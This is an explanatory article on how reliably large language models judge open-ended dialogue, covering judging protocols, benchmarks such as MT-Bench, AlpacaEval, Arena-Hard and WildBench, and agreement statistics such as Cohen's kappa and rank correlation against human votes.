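# How reliable are language models as judges of open-ended dialogue, and how do the judge and its prompt change the scores?

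## What is an LLM judge, and what makes up a judging protocol?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the answers of other language models. The judge reads a user's request and one or two answers, then returns a verdict, either a preference or a number. A program combines hundreds of verdicts into one score for the candidate model, the model that wrote the answers. Researchers began using the method for chat assistants in 2023, and *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the dominant way to rank language models by 2026. Throughout that time, there have been doubts about whether the verdicts match what people would decide, and about how much a score depends on the judge model and the wording of its instructions.

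### Why open-ended answers need a judge

Most older benchmarks have an answer key. In MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, the model answers with a letter and a program checks it against the key. Nobody can write a key for a request like "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", because thousands of quite different posts would satisfy it.

Exams with keys also miss much of what users care about. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took LLaMA-7B, a base model with no training as an assistant, and trained it further on about 3,000 good conversations. Its MMLU score barely moved, from 35.2 to 37.3. Its score from a GPT-4 judge rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. (That second figure already assumes that the judge is right, but users do strongly prefer tuned assistants to base models.)

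Before LLM judges, the standard automatic measures for free text counted overlapping words. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences in an output also occur in a reference text. ROUGE, from summarisation, measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Zheng and colleagues call both ineffective for open questions, though they don't test this. Two excellent posts about Hawaii may share little beyond the place names, and so score badly against each other. A worse problem is that a wrong answer can score well. One maths question in the same paper asks for f(2) when f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The answer is 0, but the sentence "the value of f(2) is 4" differs from the correct one by a single character and would earn nearly full marks for overlap. Newer measures such as BERTScore compare learned representations of the text instead of exact words. They still need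 references, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it is hard to collect a set diverse enough to cover all the valid answers.

People can grade such answers, but human grading is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and paid each of them $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. They collected around 3,000 votes on six models. At a dollar a question, one human judgment on each of the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, a later benchmark, would cost $500 per candidate model. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of an LLM judge at $20, which covers two verdicts on every prompt. A developer who wants to compare a dozen versions of a model in a week has little choice but to use an LLM judge.

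### Three forms of judging

Zheng and colleagues set out three forms of judging, and the later benchmarks mostly use one of them or a mixture.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees a request and two answers, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. The default prompt asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, and to explain its reasoning briefly before giving a verdict. Pairwise comparison can detect small differences between two good answers, but the number of pairs grows quickly, since n models make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 34 models with published grades in Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* record would make 561 pairs. Benchmark builders usually avoid this problem by comparing every candidate's answers with the stored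 answers of one fixed model, called a baseline.

In *single-answer grading*, the judge sees one answer and scores it, usually from 1 to 10. The number of judgments grows only linearly with the number of models, and preferences can still be derived by comparing the scores of two answers. Zheng and colleagues expected that a judge might give the same score to two answers of slightly different quality, and that absolute scores would likely shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. They inferred the second drawback but did not measure it.

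*Reference-guided grading* adds a solution to the problem, called the reference answer, to either of the other forms. In maths and reasoning, GPT-4 sometimes approved a wrong answer to a problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, apparently because it followed the faulty working in front of it. To address this, GPT-4 first solves the problem without seeing the candidates' answers, and its solution is then pasted into the judging prompt. The quality of the reference answer therefore depends on the model that wrote it. Correctness and helpfulness also replace the six qualities as the judging criteria.

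A judge of dialogue also needs the earlier turns to make sense of the later ones. Zheng and colleagues first tried a separate prompt for each turn. In one case, the user had asked two assistants for ideas and then for a concrete plan for "your second example". GPT-4 took the second example from the wrong assistant's list and marked down the assistant that had done as the user asked. Such mistakes became much rarer once the prompt showed both conversations in full.

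### One question, from answer to score

MT-Bench, the benchmark from the same paper, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. In one writing question, the model must first write an engaging blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

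The candidate writes its post and then receives the second request with that post still in the conversation. Candidates therefore face slightly different second tasks, since a long post is more work to rewrite than a short one. A script copies the first request and the post into a template and sends the result to GPT-4. The template contains the six qualities and instructions to give a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets.

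If GPT-4 writes a few sentences of praise and ends with an 8 in brackets, a program searches the reply for the brackets and records the 8. The explanation is not used after that, though a person can read it later to check the judge's reasons. If the brackets are missing, the program cannot record a verdict. GPT-4 made no such errors when Zheng and colleagues tested its output format in pairwise comparisons, but Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, failed on between 22.5% and 78.8% of items, depending on the prompt. It tended to state its preference in an ordinary sentence that the program could not read.

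For the second turn, the judge sees the whole conversation and is told to focus on the second answer. If three sentences of the rewritten post begin with "The", GPT-4 might give it a 4. The MT-Bench score is the plain average of 160 ratings, made up of the 8, the 4 and 158 others. Changing the 4 to a 5 would raise the score by 1/160, or about 0.006 points. In *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, a post by LMSYS, the group behind the benchmark, Vicuna-13B averaged 6.81 on first turns and 5.96 on second turns, or 6.39 overall.

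The pairwise version of the same question puts two complete conversations in the prompt and asks the judge to answer A or B for the better one, or C for a tie. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. They counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and recorded a tie when the two runs conflicted.

### How the main benchmarks differ

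Later benchmarks keep this basic structure but change most of its parts. They include AlpacaEval 2 (Dubois and colleagues), the first version of Arena-Hard (Li and colleagues), and *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which uses harder requests from real users. Lushtaku and colleagues tabulate the original settings of several benchmarks, including Arena-Hard v2.0.

| Benchmark | Items | Baseline | Default judge | What the prompt asks for | How verdicts become a score |
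|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | None for the headline score | GPT-4 | Short explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10; reference answers for maths and similar questions | Mean of 160 ratings |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single-turn instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | One token naming the better answer | Mean probability of preferring the candidate, then a correction for length |
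| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 single-turn prompts | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | The judge's own answer first, then one of five labels from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better" | Both answer orders; a statistical model turns the labels into a win rate against the baseline |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 prompts | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 in the code, Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard | The same five labels | As v0.1, with separate baselines by category and a correction for length and formatting |
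| WildBench (WB-Reward) | 1,024 tasks, some with earlier turns | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat | GPT-4 Turbo | Analysis against a checklist, then one of five outcomes | +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 per task, averaged over tasks and baselines |
| WildBench (WB-Score) | The same 1,024 tasks | None | GPT-4 Turbo | Strengths and weaknesses against the checklist, then a rating from 1 to 10 | Mean of (rating − 5) × 2 |

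AlpacaEval 2 is unusual in that the verdict is a probability. The program reads off how much probability the judge puts on each of the two options, so an item can count as 0.95 of a win or 0.55 of one. If f stands for that probability, x for an instruction, and z_m and z_b for the answers of candidate m and baseline b, the raw score is

$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right],$$

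the average over the 805 instructions as a percentage. A model compared with itself gets exactly 50. The published version then fits a regression to the judge's preferences, estimates how much of each came from the difference in length, and recomputes the win rate with that difference at zero.

Arena-Hard's five labels let a heavy defeat cost more than a narrow one. Li and colleagues feed the labels into a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength β and takes the chance that model i beats model j to be

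$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

Its judge also has to answer the prompt itself before assessing the other answers, so every verdict includes a kind of reference answer.

WildBench has a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. For an essay on the G20 summit, one item is whether the essay exceeds the 1,200 words the user wanted. Lin and colleagues generated the checklists with both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to avoid relying on one model's criteria, then reviewed them by hand. WildBench also compares each model with three baselines on a scale from −100 to +100, and the score depends heavily on the baseline. With the same answers and the same judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored −19 against GPT-4 Turbo, +31.9 against Claude 3 Haiku and +50.2 against Llama-2-70B-chat. The leaderboard reports the average, 21.

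The benchmarks' test items differ as much as their scoring does. AlpacaEval includes questions as easy as naming the capital of Australia, and more than 20 requests for recipes. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard v0.1 by filtering 200,000 prompts from real users for difficulty, and Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging make up over 57% of the resulting set. Very little of this material is dialogue in the full sense. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v0.1 consist of single exchanges, while WildBench supplies up to four earlier turns as a fixed history and grades only the next reply. Of the four, only MT-Bench has the candidate model continue from its own first answer, and only for one more turn.

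### Chatbot Arena, the human yardstick

To check whether these scores are meaningful, researchers compare them with human judgements, usually from Chatbot Arena, a public website that LMSYS opened in May 2023. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month and has since collected over three million on more than 400 models. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models added in late September 2026.

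The votes become ratings on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where the gap between two ratings stands for an expected win rate:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, and LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, fits that model directly. In June 2023, GPT-4 was rated 1227 and Vicuna-13B 1061, which implies GPT-4 would win about 72% of their contests.

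The main advantage of the Arena's votes is that there are far more of them than any laboratory could pay for. Voters also judge answers to questions they wanted answered, without knowing which company's model they are reading, and the supply of new prompts makes the test hard to prepare for. Dubois and colleagues nonetheless call the Arena only a "silver standard", since visitors may reward surface qualities and miss, say, a factual error. A judge that matched the Arena perfectly would have the same weakness. Arena-Hard v0.1 also takes its prompts from the Arena, which gives it an advantage over benchmarks with other questions in reproducing the Arena's ranking.

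### Agreement rate, kappa and rank correlation

The *agreement rate* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It means little unless one knows whether ties were counted. Two raters who guess at random agree on a third of the items when there are three possible verdicts, including a tie, and on half when ties are left out. In the same set of comparisons on first-turn MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 matched human experts on 66% of votes with ties counted and 85% without.

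An LLM judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority, which takes no special insight into the answers. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human–human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement with them is two thirds.

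*Cohen's kappa* corrects the agreement rate for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random in their own observed proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 85% of two-way verdicts, and each prefers the candidate to the baseline half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If the candidate were much stronger, each rater might prefer it on 90% of items. Out of 1,000 items, they might both pick the candidate on 825, both pick the baseline on 25, and differ on 150. They would still agree 85% of the time, but chance agreement would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa would fall to (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about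 0.17.

If a person prefers the candidate on 90% of items, a judge that always picks the candidate without reading anything will agree with the person on 90% of items, but its kappa will be exactly 0. Such lopsided results are common when every candidate is compared with one fixed baseline. Llama-2-7B-chat had a win rate of 4.6% on Arena-Hard v0.1, so always choosing the baseline would match the GPT-4 Turbo judge on roughly 95% of that model's items.

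*Rank correlation* compares finished leaderboards instead of single items. Spearman's rho works from the difference d between a model's places in two lists of n models, and Kendall's tau from the number of pairs of models that the lists put in the same order (C) or in opposite orders (D):

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

(The formulas assume no ties.) Rho and tau both run from −1, for reversed lists, to 1, for identical ones. For example, among models with both kinds of score on the LMSYS leaderboard of June 2023, MT-Bench put GPT-4 first, then GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Claude-instant-v1 and Guanaco-33B. Arena voters gave the same order except that they put GPT-3.5 fourth, behind both Claude models. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Two of the ten pairs are in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60.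 But GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and Claude-instant-v1 had nearly equal MT-Bench scores of 7.94, 7.90 and 7.85. GPT-3.5 led Claude-instant-v1 by a total of about 14 rating points over 160 ratings, and rank correlation treats a gap that small the same as a large one.

A judge can misjudge many individual items and still rank models well. Suppose it reverses one verdict in five at random. A model with a true win rate of 60% then scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, one at 50% stays at 50%, and one at 40% scores 44%. The gaps shrink, but with enough items the ranking stays the same. However, mistakes that consistently favour one model's style can change the ranking even when the agreement rate is high.

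### The parts that can vary

A judging protocol is everything that turns answers into a score, and two protocols with the same benchmark name may share very little. Arena-Hard changed its items, baselines, default judge and aggregation between versions. Lushtaku and colleagues ran both versions with one judge and one judging prompt of their own, so that only the items and baselines differed, and Qwen3.5-9B still went from a win rate of 81% on v0.1 to 50% on v2.0. The parts open to change are these:

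- The judge model, including its snapshot, the dated and fixed version that a provider offers. Providers can also alter or retire a closed model, and then nobody can repeat the original run.
- The judging prompt: its criteria, the layout of the conversation, the scale, and whether the judge explains itself before the verdict. MT-Bench's prompt lists depth and level of detail among the virtues of an answer, while Arena-Hard v0.1 asks for concision, so a long and thorough answer could fare well under one and badly under the other.
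- Reference answers and checklists, and who or what wrote them.
- The baseline, or the set of baselines.
- The order of the two answers, which may be fixed, random (as in AlpacaEval) or run both ways.
- The judge's sampling settings, chiefly temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its output, and the number of repeat runs.
- Parsing, meaning the rule that extracts a verdict from the judge's text and the treatment of replies that contain none.
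- Aggregation. Lushtaku and colleagues have the judge score both answers from 0 to 10 and convert the difference into a probability with a logistic curve. A result of 10 to 9 then counts as 57% of a win and 10 to 1 as 94%, where a plain win-or-lose rule would treat the two alike.

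## Do judges' verdicts agree with people's?

Much of the confidence in LLM judges comes from a 2023 experiment in which Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench with the votes of 58 human raters they considered experts. The answers came from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers, and the raters judged a random selection. The raters received nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, but were also asked to use the tie button sparingly. They could see a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions, and could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident.

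In a second test, Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast from 2,114 IP addresses, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude judge the same pairs of responses.

| Who is compared | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an expert, second turn | 66% | 85% |
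| Two experts, second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and an Arena voter | 54% | 83% |
| Claude and an Arena voter | 53% | 84% |
| Two raters guessing at random | 33% | 50% |

The paper's main claim is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. This matches the results in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, the two agreement rates are also similar, but both are much lower.

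### What disappears with the ties

The right-hand column leaves out every comparison in which either rater called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. On first turns, 859 of 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and an expert remained, so the 85% figure covers only 64% of them.

The published figures also allow a rough calculation for the other 36%. GPT-4 and the expert agreed in about a third of these cases, meaning that the expert called a tie and GPT-4 either did the same or gave inconsistent verdicts. When at least one of two experts called a tie, the other did too just over a quarter of the time. Experts therefore often disagreed with GPT-4, and with each other, about which answers were equally good.

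Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better, because it drops the comparisons where a judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places, which are the ones that are hard for that judge. GPT-3.5's agreement with the Arena votes was ten points below GPT-4's with ties counted, but only four points below without them. The figure without ties used 1,567 of GPT-3.5's 3,061 comparisons and 1,944 of GPT-4's 3,066.

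The comparison with people has the same problem. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, and the right-hand column omits pairs where its two verdicts differed. The experts voted only once, so the column still includes any votes they would have changed on a second look. The 85% and 81% therefore don't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a graduate student. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with an expert about as often as another expert did, three points more often on first turns and one point less often on second turns.

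When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the original disagreement may therefore have come from hasty voting. But a fluent explanation can also be persuasive even when it is wrong, and the researchers did not show experts who agreed with GPT-4 an argument for the other answer as a comparison.

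### Easy pairs and hard pairs

The 85% is also an average, and agreement varied with how closely matched the two models were. With ties excluded, GPT-4 and the experts agreed about 70% of the time on the most closely matched pairs and nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs.

Part of the reason is that a large difference in quality is easier to see. If one answer is a useful plan and the other repeats a single sentence, two raters will probably agree on which is better. GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first on 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and on 98.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B.

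Chance agreement is also higher when one side nearly always wins, as in the earlier example of a judge that always picks the candidate. A nearly perfect agreement score on GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B may therefore be weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

Kappa does not necessarily remove this effect. Benchmarks usually shuffle the answers so that the labels A and B each win about half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50% in the kappa calculation, even if one model nearly always wins. A judge that recognised the stronger model by its style and always chose it could therefore earn a high kappa across a mixture of strong and weak models, but it would do much worse if all the models were about equally good.

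### Twenty-one judges on the same votes

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the comparison with 21 judge models from nine providers, using versions available in March and April 2026. They ran them on three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 pairs of answers and the experts' votes.
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs whose labels record which answer is objectively correct.
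- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs in which one answer is already marked as the better one.

Including repeat runs and tests for bias, this came to about 541,000 judgments.

On MT-Bench, agreement with the human votes ranged from 78.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 85.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, excluding human ties. The judges' kappas were only 0.376 to 0.511. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to the correction for chance.

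Chance can't explain a gap of this size. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, the definition of kappa gives

$$p_o - \kappa = \frac{p_e}{1-p_e}\,(1-p_o).$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of items, but its reported kappa is 0.511, a gap of 34 points. If there were two equally common verdicts, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) would be 0.5, and the gap would equal the rate of disagreement, about 15 points, for a kappa of 0.70. With three equally common verdicts, p_e would be a third and the gap only 7.5 points. For chance agreement alone to produce the 34-point gap, p_e would have to be 0.69. The judge and the people would each have to choose the same position, such as answer A, about 81% of the time, but Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench's labels as balanced.

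More likely, the two figures cover different items. The paper defines its agreement rate only over items that the human rater did not call a tie. It doesn't mention this exclusion when defining kappa, and elsewhere it describes MT-Bench as a three-way choice between A, B and a tie, with chance agreement of about a third. At that level of chance, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% raw agreement, almost the same as the 66% that GPT-4 achieved in 2023 with ties counted.

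A made-up example shows how ties can do this. Suppose people call a tie on 20% of items and otherwise favour A and B equally. Suppose also that a judge never calls a tie but matches people on 85% of the items where they have a preference. Its agreement with people is 85% when ties are excluded and 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% when they are included. Chance agreement with ties included is 40%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.47, which is in the middle of the reported range.

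RewardBench's labels contain no ties, so if ties are the cause, the simple formula for two balanced verdicts should work there and fail on MT-Bench.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | Kappa expected | Kappa reported | RewardBench agreement | Kappa expected | Kappa reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.698 | 0.511 | 95.6% | 0.912 | 0.898 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.672 | 0.457 | 94.0% | 0.880 | 0.879 |
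| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.664 | 0.451 | 88.3% | 0.766 | 0.745 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.606 | 0.392 | 85.2% | 0.704 | 0.679 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.576 | 0.376 | 90.1% | 0.802 | 0.798 |

The expected and reported values differ by at most about 0.03 on RewardBench and by around 0.2 on MT-Bench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, chance accounts for roughly 15 of the 34 points, and putting the ties back in accounts for the other 19.

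Norman and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that balanced labels raise the agreement expected by chance. For a given number of labels, chance agreement is lowest when all of them are equally common. With two labels, that minimum is 50%. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, calculate that chance agreement rises to 90.5% if one label makes up 95% of the total. The gap is smaller on RewardBench mainly because judges disagree with its labels less often. Its labels are balanced because Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions themselves.

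Their advice to report kappa with raw agreement is still sensible, as long as both cover the same items. Which items to include depends on what the judge is for. Testing whether two versions of a model are equally good requires a judge that can recognise a tie, so the lower figures, which include ties, apply. If the judge only has to find the better answer where people see a difference, the figures without ties are more relevant.

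These judges could probably have done better, because Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in the models that have it. They did this to keep the comparison even and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdicts. Even so, the MT-Bench results changed strikingly little in three years. GPT-4's 66% agreement in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49 if chance agreement is one third, and only one of the 21 newer judges clearly exceeded that.

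Disagreement among the human voters may be limiting the MT-Bench scores, because a better judge can't show its improvement on items where people don't agree on the right verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released almost two years apart, have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench GPT-4o scores 0.309 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.606.

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured this disagreement on the 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human votes. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle any number of raters and give less weight to small disagreements, such as a tie against a win. Alpha was 0.478 between people, 0.396 between people and GPT-4, and 0.426 between people and Qwen 3, an open model from 2025. All three are well below 0.8, the level researchers commonly take as good agreement.

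### When all the models are strong

MT-Bench's votes cover models from early 2023, some of them very weak. Lushtaku and colleagues ran a harder test using recent Arena votes from the LMArena-140K collection. For each of the 20 models with the most votes, they drew 100 English prompts and compared judges' verdicts with the original voters'.

With the standard judging prompt, kappa between the judges' verdicts and people's ranged from 0.11 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.17 for Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 3.1 Flash, with margins of error of about ±0.03. Skywork-Critic-70B, which was trained specifically to judge, scored lower, at 0.08. If the two verdicts are equally common, a kappa of 0.17 means the judge and people agree on 58.5% of items, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

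Most of these judges are small or cheap models, and kappa rose with size within the Qwen3.5 family, from 0.12 to 0.15. But the choice of judges can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the same judge, DeepSeek V3.2, had a kappa of 0.486 on MT-Bench and 0.13 on the Arena votes. The judging prompts also differed between the two studies, but the votes and the models being compared probably matter much more.

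Lushtaku and colleagues also judged 200 items themselves, in English and French, and reached a kappa of about 0.2 with the original voters. They write that the LLM judges did better, but the judges' kappa of 0.17 is slightly lower. With only 200 items, the human figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way, so the test can't show whether the judges or the researchers predicted the votes better, and both predicted them poorly.

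Some of this disagreement arises because the models are closely matched. On the Arena's rating scale, a model with a 400-point lead should win 91% of votes, and one with a 50-point lead should win 57%. A judge that always chose the stronger model would agree with people at those same rates. To do better among strong models, a judge has to pick the better answer on each prompt, and often both answers are fine.

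Differences in taste explain some of the remaining disagreement. An Arena visitor who asks for a dinner recipe may want something quick or something with an unusual ingredient. The visitor knows this preference when voting, but the judge can only infer it from the prompt. Two visitors could reasonably vote in opposite ways on the same prompt and the same two answers, and no judge can agree with both.

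Newer judges still often disagree with people. *DSArena* (2026) compares AI agents that analyse data and write reports. On 500 comparisons, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro agreed with human votes 66.2%, 67.2% and 66.6% of the time. These rates are within a point of each other even though the models come from different companies. The human votes themselves may largely limit how high agreement can go, but the models could also share blind spots.

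### How high could agreement go?

A judge that sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as in the earlier example of three voters. The rate of agreement between humans is therefore not an upper limit for a judge, though people often treat it as one. How far a judge can exceed it depends on how divided people are.

Suppose that on every item a share q of people prefers the more popular answer, and that A and B are equally often the popular one. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person with probability q. In terms of kappa,

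$$\kappa_{\text{two people}} = (2q-1)^2, \qquad \kappa_{\text{best judge}} = 2q-1,$$

so the best possible judge reaches the square root of the human figure. If people agree with each other on 58% of items, q is 0.7. Kappa between people is then only 0.16, but a perfect judge would reach 0.40.

In practice q varies from item to item, and the ceiling lies somewhere between the human kappa and its square root. It equals the human kappa if people are unanimous on some items and evenly split on all the others, because any verdict on an evenly split item agrees with only half of the people. It equals the square root if every item has the same moderate majority.

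For recent Arena votes, a kappa of 0.2 between people means that the highest kappa a judge could reach with those votes is between 0.20 and 0.45. A judge with a kappa of 0.17 could therefore be close to that limit or at less than half of it. To narrow the range, researchers would need several people to vote on the same pair of answers, but the Arena collects only one vote per pair, from the person who wrote the prompt.

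On MT-Bench without ties, experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, which implies that the highest agreement a judge could reach with an expert is somewhere between 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% was already in that range, as were most of the scores in the 2026 study. This estimate is rough because it assumes that votes are independent and experts are interchangeable, but it suggests that judges have little room to improve on this measure.

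Zheng and colleagues estimated the ceiling more directly by comparing each expert's vote with the majority vote on the same item, but that majority includes the expert's own vote. They got 90% without ties and 81% with them, the latter well above GPT-4's 66%. If an item has only two votes, an expert scores 1 when they match and 0.5 when they split. Agreement of 81% between experts without ties then becomes (1 + 0.81)/2, or 90.5%, and 63% with ties becomes 81.5%. The published figures are almost exactly these, so they are probably very weak evidence of how a larger panel would vote.

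The choice of target can also make the judge look better than it is. Many studies measure how well the judge agrees with the average of several people's ratings, then compare that with how well individual people agree with each other. An average is less noisy than a single rating, so the judge has the easier task. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this in three software tasks: summarising code, describing a change to it, and rating its readability. They compared each person's scores with the median of the other raters' scores, much as they compared the judge's scores with the median of the whole panel.

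The best judges from the original studies fell below this human baseline on all three tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. Some judges seemed to do better than people on items where the raters disagreed. To test this, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used the rest of the panel to determine which items were contested. On the code summaries, the human showed the same apparent advantage. The panel's members look worse on contested items partly because those items are selected for the members' disagreement, which does not put anyone outside the panel at the same disadvantage.

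In a fair comparison, a model judge can match people's verdicts as well as another person does. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a study in which 288 people chose the more persuasive of two texts. Pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118, while the judge matched the majority 72% of the time. The gap between those percentages proves little, because one measures agreement with another individual and the other measures agreement with a majority. But the researchers also left out one person at a time and compared how closely that person and the judge matched everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person 84% of the time.

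Agreement also depends on how clear the criterion is. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. For the quality of the answer, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between two people. For two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% of the human level. Because the judges fell further short of the human level on these criteria, disagreement among people doesn't fully explain the low correlations.

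GPT-4 has sometimes agreed with people less often than people agree with each other. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual assistant, reports an experiment in which people repeated pairwise ratings on 100 prompts in Spanish, French, Russian, English and Serbian. They agreed with the earlier human ratings 67.4% of the time on average, with ties allowed (kappa 0.38). GPT-4 agreed with people about 61% of the time on average, and its agreement was lower than the human figure in every language except French. In Serbian it was 46%, compared with 57% between people.

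### Do the votes measure quality?

A judge that predicted human votes as well as possible still might not be measuring the quality of the answers. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, using ideas from measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with how to measure abstract things such as intelligence or democracy.

Agreement with people is evidence of convergent validity, which means that a new measure gives similar results to an established one. A new thermometer that matches an accurate old one probably works, but if the old one is faulty, the match only shows that both have the same fault. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted human ratings as the standard for LLM judges without first checking that the ratings measure what they are supposed to.

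Even when an LLM judge's scores correlate highly with human ratings, it can be unclear what the judge and the raters have in common. Studies of human evaluation have found vague instructions, missing definitions and little agreement on what terms such as "fluency" mean. Chehbouni and colleagues trace one case through SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries. Its raters saw five summaries at once and scored fluency, defined for them as well-written and grammatical sentences, from 1 to 5. Later studies compared LLM judges with these ratings, but gave the judges other definitions, or none, and scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100.

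It is even less clear what the votes used for chat assistants measure. Under the MT-Bench instructions, raters consider six qualities, from accuracy to creativity, in a single choice and decide for themselves how to weigh them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Two raters and a judge model can therefore pick the same winner for three completely different reasons.

People and LLM judges also make some of the same mistakes, which raises their agreement rate. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) summarises research in which crowdworkers flagged fewer errors in text with an assertive tone. In another study it covers, both people and LLM judges were more likely to prefer answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers were correct.

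*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple predictors given only surface features of the two answers matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. With ties left out, random guessing would match 50% and good judges match about 85%. The predictors therefore achieved around half of a good judge's improvement over random guessing, without assessing whether either answer was true.

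Agreement in the high sixties is therefore weak evidence that a judge has understood the answers. This doesn't prove that judges or voters rely on appearance. Better answers are often longer and better organised, so a predictor can succeed with these features even if people are responding to the content.

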